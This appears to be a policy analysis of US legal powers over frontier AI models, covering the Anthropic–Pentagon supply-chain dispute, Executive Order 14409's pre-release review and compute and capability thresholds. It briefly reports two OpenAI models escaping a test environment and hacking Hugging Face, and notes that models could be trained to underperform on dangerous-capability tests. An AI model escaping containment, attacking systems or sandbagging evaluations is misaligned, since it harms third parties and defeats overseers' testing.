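The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses it to run most US sanctions. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the government could restrict access to a model on a server without having to show, as it would under export law, that a user received any technology.

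It has drawbacks too. The Berman Amendment bars the government from using the act to control "informational materials", and a model's answers look a lot like information. Legion made this argument in its complaint. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Courts sometimes let OFAC act first and hear the target afterwards, for example when a suspected terrorist group could otherwise move its money. That reason applies poorly to a model that sits on its developer's own servers.

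President Trump used the act in 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. The order lets the Commerce Department ban transactions in technology from a foreign adversary. Commerce makes an initial finding and normally gives the parties 30 days to respond before it decides, which is fairly generous by the standards of security law. Because the order is meant for imports, it would suit a ban on a Chinese model in American offices much better than a ban on foreigners using an American one.

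### Supply chain exclusions

Two statutes let the government shut a supplier out of sensitive contracts as a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic.

The older one, 10 USC 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. The risk has to come from an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The statute does not require the Secretary of Defense to hear from the company before excluding it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to committees of Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the Under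 Secretary for Intelligence.

The newer statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 USC 4713. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The agency must normally notify the company and let it respond before deciding, but it can delay both steps when there is an urgent national security need. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, the company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear the case.

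The dispute began in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. It refused, and soon after the deadline he announced on X that he was directing his department to designate it a supply chain risk and that the decision was "final".

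Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the supporting memorandum on March 2, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the actual determination under the 2018 act until March 19.

### The California ruling

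Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation under section 3252 on August 27. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors but called them harmless. Michael had written the risk assessment in place of the Under Secretary for Intelligence while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had looked for them. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome, and she could not assume that here.

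She also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. On March 2, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed the company about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had even less legal basis, as the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost one claim, that President Trump had exceeded his authority by telling every agency to stop using its products. But Lin found that the orders several agencies issued to carry out his instruction violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

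The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. She refused, partly because the errors went beyond procedure. The government had also not shown that her blocking the measures since March had caused any harm.

The America First Policy Institute sides with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a real problem for a military buyer and a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do.

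### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act as requiring no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the statutory definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the judges' definitions of "manipulate" as to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and of "deny" as to decline to grant or allow it. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model to deny its use.

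CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects that this turns an open contract term into a security threat. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from the fact that Anthropic has no access to installed models. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, that Anthropic shapes each one through training, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin had also considered future versions, and pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to install it. Testing addresses the fear of hidden sabotage, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants a model without the refusals. That buyer has a contract dispute, which Henderson thought the statute should not cover.

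Anthropic objected that Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the act requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind, so in the majority's view Anthropic could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the need to move quickly allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion. On less intrusive measures, it accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" and that he did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

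The reasoning on notice is the weakest part of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final before the Pentagon wrote down its reasons, so his refusal to reconsider three months later shows little about what an open-minded official would have done in February. The reasoning also gives agencies an incentive to skip notice, because they can hear the company later, reject its arguments and cite the rejection as proof that notice didn't matter. In the majority's favour, Anthropic did eventually see the Pentagon's materials and answer them.

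The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts disagree more sharply about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

The legal status of both designations could still change. Anthropic has petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured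 the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, and until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. The designation under section 3252 is no longer in force, though the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

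### Compelled supply and ordinary purchasing

At the February 24 meeting Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President put national defence orders ahead of a company's other business. He suggested that it could force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Lin saw a contradiction, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. It is uncertain whether an order under the act could make a company rewrite its contract terms or retrain a model. The act is a poor tool for stopping a release, since its main purpose is to increase supply. The reporting scheme in President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on this act.

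Ordinary purchasing law would have been enough to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. If officials think a company is unfit for any federal work, they can debar it after giving it notice and a chance to object. Other contractors then generally may not give the company subcontracts above $45,000, except for commercial off-the-shelf items. The Pentagon told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers could not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned that concern.

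Officials cannot use any of these purchasing powers to keep a model from the public; they have to use export or emergency law, which gives the company fewer rights before the decision.

| Power | Notice to the company | Required findings | Reasons | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter, 15 CFR 744.22(b) | The letter itself | Unacceptable risk of military intelligence use | Conclusion only, in practice | Constitutional claims or clear excess of power |
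| Emerging technology controls, 50 USC 4817 | Public comment when agencies identify the technology | Essential to national security | None specified for an interim letter | Same as for an export letter |
| Emergency economic powers | Usually none beforehand | National emergency from a largely foreign threat | President reports to Congress | Yes, usually afterwards |
| Executive Order 13873 | Initial finding, then 30 days to answer | Foreign adversary link and undue risk | Written decision | Yes |
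| Supply chain risk, 10 USC 3252 | None required by the statute beforehand | Exclusion necessary, no less intrusive measure | To Congress, with alternatives considered | District court |
| Supply chain risk, 41 USC 4713 | Beforehand, unless urgent | Exclusion necessary, no less intrusive measure | To the company and Congress | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Defense Production Act | The order itself | Needed for national defence | None in detail | Yes |
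| Debarment | Before the decision is final | Cause, such as fraud or serious breach of contract | Written decision | District court |

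## The pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

Officials used export and purchasing law against models that were already on the market or in military use. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is meant to let them examine a model earlier, while its developer can still fix it or hold it back.

### The procedure in section 3

The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up a test for determining which models qualify and an arrangement for developers to submit them.

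The test is a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at tasks such as breaking into computer systems. The NSA director decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's assessment.

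A developer who takes part first asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and officials also work together to choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model before everyone else, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

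In the text printed in the Federal Register, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as the last month before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so a developer could finish the review on time and still wait weeks before a general release.

Section 3 also has no provision for a model that does badly. It doesn't provide for a verdict, a deadline for the NSA director's decision, a duty to give reasons or an appeal. These omissions make sense in a voluntary exchange of information, because a company that dislikes the result can release its model anyway, but they become serious if the company can't do so.

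The clause that rules out mandatory licensing covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick did not contradict the order's text when he used export law against Anthropic ten days after the President signed it.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft that the President declined to sign in May. The licensing clause is there word for word, so it was not a late concession to industry. The draft also includes the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and the choice of trusted partners. The main difference is the review period, which was 90 days in the draft and is shorter in the signed order. David Sacks had reportedly warned the President that a review could slow American companies down and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The shorter period addressed only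 the first concern.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already commented on a draft. On August 4, the national cyber director's office went through the document with more than ten companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to 高's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). Officials told the companies that the document would not be published.

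Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Several of them told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework defines neither of the last two terms clearly. This definition is looser than the order's, under which cyber capability decides whether a model is covered. Perhaps the sources left out the benchmark. If they didn't, officials can cover a model for reasons that the benchmark does not measure, so a model that is strong in biology but mediocre at hacking could be covered.

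The sources also said that the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model, but this leaves the earlier stages of development unexamined. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. The break-in resulted from OpenAI's own testing, and a review that starts shortly before release could have prevented it only if the models had already reached that stage.

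The framework leaves out open models, which seems backwards on security grounds because nobody can recall their weights if a problem turns up after release. The best defence of the exemption is that a voluntary American scheme cannot reach Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. Reviewing only American open models would handicap them against Chinese ones.

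Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, expects the exemption for open models to help Chinese developers too, presumably because they compete with closed American models that go through review. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering including open models in the review.

### The demands for publication

According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

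Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the administration a letter about the review. They asked what standards officials use to evaluate models, questioned the basis for the export order against Anthropic, and called for clear rules instead of shifting instructions from the White House. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was also demanding publication.

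Protect Democracy, a nonprofit often critical of the administration, requested government records under the federal Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1 (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the legal authority for it.

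On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. The only record on the framework's legal basis is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which includes discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

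The government's letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption for national security protects only classified information, but in August a White House official had defended the secrecy to Axios by saying that the administration did not have to share a document with the whole public just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework after that remark, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Officials had also let three companies comment on a draft, which makes it harder to believe that every line of the seven pages is too dangerous to release.

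The government also invoked an exemption for privileged material such as internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had filed his own request and argued in August that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, and the White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

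### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government influenced a release under the order five weeks before the framework existed. On June 26 OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) to a small group of partners only. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" on social media.

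OpenAI's statement and the press reports differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which implies that the company chose them itself. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. The records in the Protect Democracy case support the press account, because they include messages to AI labs about which partners officials had cleared. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before the launch.

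According to TechSpot, the administration reasoned that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. This is a sensible reason to hold back Sol, the most capable of the three. It applies less clearly to Terra, which OpenAI described as roughly matching the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. A cheaper model lets an attacker do more with the same budget, but officials are not known to have given that reason.

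On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The models came out the next day, 13 days after the limited launch. It is not clear what officials learned in that time or what standard the models had met.

OpenAI agreed to the limited launch as a stopgap while the government developed its framework, according to the Free Press Journal. Later in July, Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model (Forlini, 2026, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

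### Who gets early access

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the general aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. The best evidence of how officials choose them is again the list of withheld records, which includes 28 from June 25 to September 17. Nearly all of these are emails to AI labs that identify the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it withheld them because the partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. It seems that a lab proposes some of its customers and officials decide which of them get early access. The dates also show that officials kept clearing partners after finishing the framework.

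This method favours organisations that already buy a lot of AI. Section 2 of the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A small hospital that is not a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would not be on either company's list, and officials have announced no other way to apply. Early access is also worth money, because a large bank can scan its software for flaws before its smaller competitors can, and a software company can start building products on the new model.

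Large developers have the advantage of knowing the rules. Stan points out that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Semafor reports industry concern that companies without a briefing may stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it. The administration can fairly answer that the review is aimed at the most advanced closed models, so most small labs have nothing to submit. But a small lab that is catching up cannot tell how close it is to the threshold, and it may have to explain to investors why its launch date is uncertain.

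Secret selection also makes favouritism hard to detect. In his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out if it did. Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable ground for keeping customers' names private, but it does not justify keeping the selection criteria private.

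### Is the review licensing in practice?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, officials can refuse permission, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. As written, the review has none of these features. Just Security adds that the President could not lawfully have created them by this order, because he would need a statute authorizing them and the order does not cite one.

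Many critics think the review works like a licence in practice, including Conner on the left and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute on the right. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same case, and its author had predicted this outcome when the President signed the order. The agreement across party lines suggests the complaint isn't only partisan, but the critics rely mostly on the same two events, the export order against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6.

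GPT-5.6 fits the description fairly well. OpenAI wanted an open launch, held it back at the government's request, and went ahead after the government agreed. Nobody knows whether officials would have refused, or what they would have done if OpenAI had launched without waiting.

The export order is weaker evidence than the critics suggest. No review existed when Lutnick imposed it, so he could not have been responding to Anthropic skipping one. If Anthropic did notify the government beforehand, as a source close to the company says, the order punished a company that had cooperated, which gives others little reason to believe that cooperation will protect them. But it did show them that officials can take a model off the market in an afternoon, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the government. An Axios source described the framework as relying on companies that want to be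 in the government's "good graces".

Two other facts link the review more closely to a penalty. When Kessler told Congress about the tools at his bureau's disposal, he was talking about companies that do not follow this order's pathway. Lutnick can also bring back the controls on Anthropic if the company breaks its promise to work with the government on future releases.

Other developers have made no such public bargain, and none is known to have refused a request. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, believes a company could not refuse once the White House had decided that its model was a national security risk. That is probably true of an American company with a closed model, because the company could lose servers, government contracts and foreign customers, but it is not true of a developer who publishes the weights,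 because the framework exempts open models. "Licensing in practice" therefore describes Anthropic's position accurately and OpenAI's quite well, but it exaggerates the government's hold over the industry as a whole.

### The case for a voluntary first step

Some of the order's defenders fear coercion as much as its critics do. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that the administration did not need coercive power, because Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let the government test their models since 2024. It worried that officials who could block a release would use that power to extract political concessions, such as changes to how a model answers questions about federal policy. Conner has the same fear about the present scheme, but disagrees with the institute about whether the voluntary label prevents such abuse or hides it.

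Some people who want stronger rules later defend the order for a different reason. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order creates the basis for a mandatory system, above all a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. On this view, it makes sense to start with cyber capabilities, where testers can check whether a model broke into a system, and to let agencies gain experience before Congress gives them power to block anything. The Congressional Research Service says the order could help catch vulnerabilities earlier, but warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

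This is a good argument for the order as written. The President could not have required more without a statute, and 30 days of testing by people who know how to attack computer systems is better than no testing. But the argument depends on others being able to learn from the experiment. Congress could draft a better law if it knew how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often they found something that the developer had missed. Officials could publish those figures without revealing any test questions. The argument also depends on companies being free to refuse, since otherwise nobody can tell from their participation whether the terms are reasonable.

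The administration still describes its approach as collaboration. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, and the President called it "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). National cyber director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulation on October 1 (Starks, 2026, in *National cyber director*). These statements are decent evidence that the administration does not want a formal licensing system, but a series of requests can become an informal one without anyone planning it.

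An informal review may be worse for a developer than a formal licensing requirement. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to issue a decision, and the applicant can often appeal. Section 5 of the executive order gives companies no enforceable rights, and a company that agrees to an informal request has no formal decision to challenge. If the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 had lasted three months, OpenAI would have had very little basis for a court challenge.

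## Public criteria for which models are covered

A developer who wants to know whether the White House's review covers its next model has to ask the government. Companies at the August briefing could not scan or photograph the framework, and one of Axios's sources summed up the framework's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objecting that a company can decline the review but has no say in whether the NSA labels its model as covered.

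De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that under any replacement, a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether officials will review the model. Officials could base coverage on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, who made it, how the developer releases it, or evidence that someone has misused it. The more predictable triggers tend to be poor measures of danger.

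### Training compute

A compute threshold covers models whose training takes more than a set number of operations, meaning additions and multiplications. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so a developer needs to know the threshold before training begins.

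The standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

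Suppose a developer plans to train a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds. With half the tokens, it would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds only the European threshold.

| Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
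| 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.5 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The developer can do this calculation before training starts, so compute is a very predictable criterion. The developer can also use it to work out how to stay under the threshold. Cutting the data from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion would take the model below California's threshold and probably make it only slightly worse. Outsiders would also have trouble catching a false figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that governments rely on the numbers developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them, although Bommasani and colleagues think the companies that run the data centres could check them.

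A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As training runs grow, it covers a growing number of ordinary models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer's training runs would go from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 20 months. Meanwhile, better methods produce the same abilities with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Limits based on parameter count have the same problem. President Biden's order referred to models with "tens of billions of parameters", but NTIA's *Recommendations*, written by a Commerce Department agency under Biden, describe how Meta soon released an 8-billion-parameter model that beat its own older 70-billion-parameter model on several tests.

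The number itself is also fairly arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, find nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above 10²⁶ are particularly likely to be catastrophic. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, used that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, whose limits on the largest permitted training run vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

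### What a compute count leaves out

The worked example covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in 2025 put this later phase at 10 to 20 per cent of all training compute, and many expected the share to grow. The run with 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining. If later training makes up a tenth of the total, the total is about 1.07 × 10²⁶, and whether the model is over the limit depends on whether the rule counts later training. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a separate limit for later training, at a tenth of the limit for training as a whole.

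Models also use compute after training, when they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, performs better the more compute it uses this way. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that current compute thresholds ignore the compute a model uses when answering. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model that someone else has trained or building on parts of existing models.

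Training compute is itself difficult to define. If a large model generates the data used to train a small one, a rule has to specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. It also has to specify how to count compute when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. Two states could adopt the same threshold but answer these questions differently, and so disagree about whether a model is covered. Measuring each model separately could also miss systems in which dozens of small models work together. Such a system could be as dangerous as one large model even if each of its parts is far below the threshold.

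### Measured capability

A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. If officials worry about hacking, they can test how well a model hacks, regardless of how much compute went into it. The developer can make an informed guess from smaller models and from tests during training, but it can't be sure whether the model meets the threshold until training is over, and further training can change the result.

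A developer can cheat on the test by training the model to do badly on tasks that resemble it, while leaving the ability in place for anyone who knows how to bring it out. A developer can also choose not to investigate whether its model has dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on such properties would create a perverse incentive to do this, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them.

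Capability thresholds probably stay useful longer than compute thresholds, because a model that can shut down a hospital network is dangerous however little compute it took to train. They still need updating, since models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test, and an alarming ability may matter much less once software makers have fixed the flaws it exploits.

Defining coverage relative to other models avoids the need to update a numerical threshold. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and calls this a moving benchmark. But a developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, because that depends on how good its competitors' models are when its own is ready. A model also drops out of coverage once enough better ones appear, even if it is still dangerous.

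### The developer, the release and actual misuse

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. A company knows its own budget, so it can tell whether it will be covered before it trains anything. It could try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating such groups as one company, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. The spending threshold would also need less updating than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

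California's SB 53 adds a second condition, putting heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act in Congress also has a revenue threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of company-level triggers. A small company can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, while a threshold based on employee numbers could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending would exclude that firm but could still miss a company like DeepSeek. A company-level trigger also suits continuing duties, such as regular safety disclosures, better than a review of releases, because officials who know that OpenAI is covered would still have to decide which of its many models to examine.

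The mode of release is the easiest trigger to predict and the easiest to avoid, because the developer chooses it. Under the current framework, which exempts open models, a developer can escape review by publishing the weights. A trigger based on release also misses models that a company only uses internally, and a model's classification can be wrong a month later if the developer changes its mind or someone steals the weights.

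NTIA suggests a better use for the distinction between open and closed models. Officials would track how long open models take to match an ability that first appeared in a closed one, because restrictions on open weights work best before open models catch up. Under this approach, a plan to publish a model's weights would be a reason to test it earlier and more strictly.

Actual misuse is the most convincing evidence of danger, and it doesn't go out of date as methods change. But a developer can't predict what strangers will do with its model, and officials can confirm misuse only after the harm has happened. A criterion based on misuse also penalises the companies that monitor their users most carefully, since a developer can delay a finding by monitoring less. Somebody misuses every popular model, so a usable criterion would have to specify how serious the harm must be and require that the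 model made a real difference to it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that incident reporting start with a narrow set of tightly defined harms and expand as officials learn from the reports. The White House framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios, while the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

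### A public screen and a partly classified test

Officials can use two triggers in sequence, first one that developers can predict and then one that measures danger. A public screen would determine which models the government examines, and a partly classified test would determine which of those are dangerous. De Mooy recommends a version of this in which the government publishes and updates a compute or capability screen but keeps its detailed benchmarks secret. The 2026 order has the classified test but not the public screen.

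A developer would check its plans against the screen before training. If the screen covered the model, the developer would tell the government and later give officials access to the model. Officials would test it on secret tasks and compare the results with a published standard. Only a model that exceeded the standard would face a delay or conditions.

Flagging a harmless model at the screening stage does fairly little harm, because the model only goes through some unnecessary testing. A mistake at the testing stage can keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through. The screen can therefore be crude as long as it is broad, so compute is a good enough criterion for it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter, and *Beyond Training* also calls them a useful pre-screen.

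The screen should not rely on compute alone. It could also cover any model with a high score on a public hacking benchmark, and any model built from, or trained on the answers of, a model that had already failed the test. These conditions would catch many of the small but capable models that a compute count misses. The screen would also need a rule for changes to an existing model, so that a large round of extra training starts a new review but a minor update doesn't.

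The EU AI Act comes closest to this design. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the regulator can also consider its test results, the size of its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. This flexibility makes the law harder to evade, but a developer whose model is just below the compute threshold can't be certain that it won't be covered.

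Test results can also show when the compute threshold needs to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute as the main trigger and capability tests to recalibrate it. If models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations began to do well on the hacking test, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be too high.

### Encryption and chip controls

For decades, American export law has used public technical thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy cites encryption key lengths and performance figures for computer hardware, which let companies work out their obligations. The Congressional Research Service likewise compares the 2026 order's treatment of AI models to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement with public control lists for goods that have both civilian and military uses.

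In the 1990s, American companies could export mass-market encryption software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A company could apply that rule without knowing how the NSA broke codes. But a 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and computers were getting faster. In 1995 a French researcher used idle workstations to break one in about eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that broke a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, in under three days. By then the limits were leaving customers abroad with weak protection, while foreign companies could sell them stronger encryption. The government dropped most of the limits on key length in 2000.

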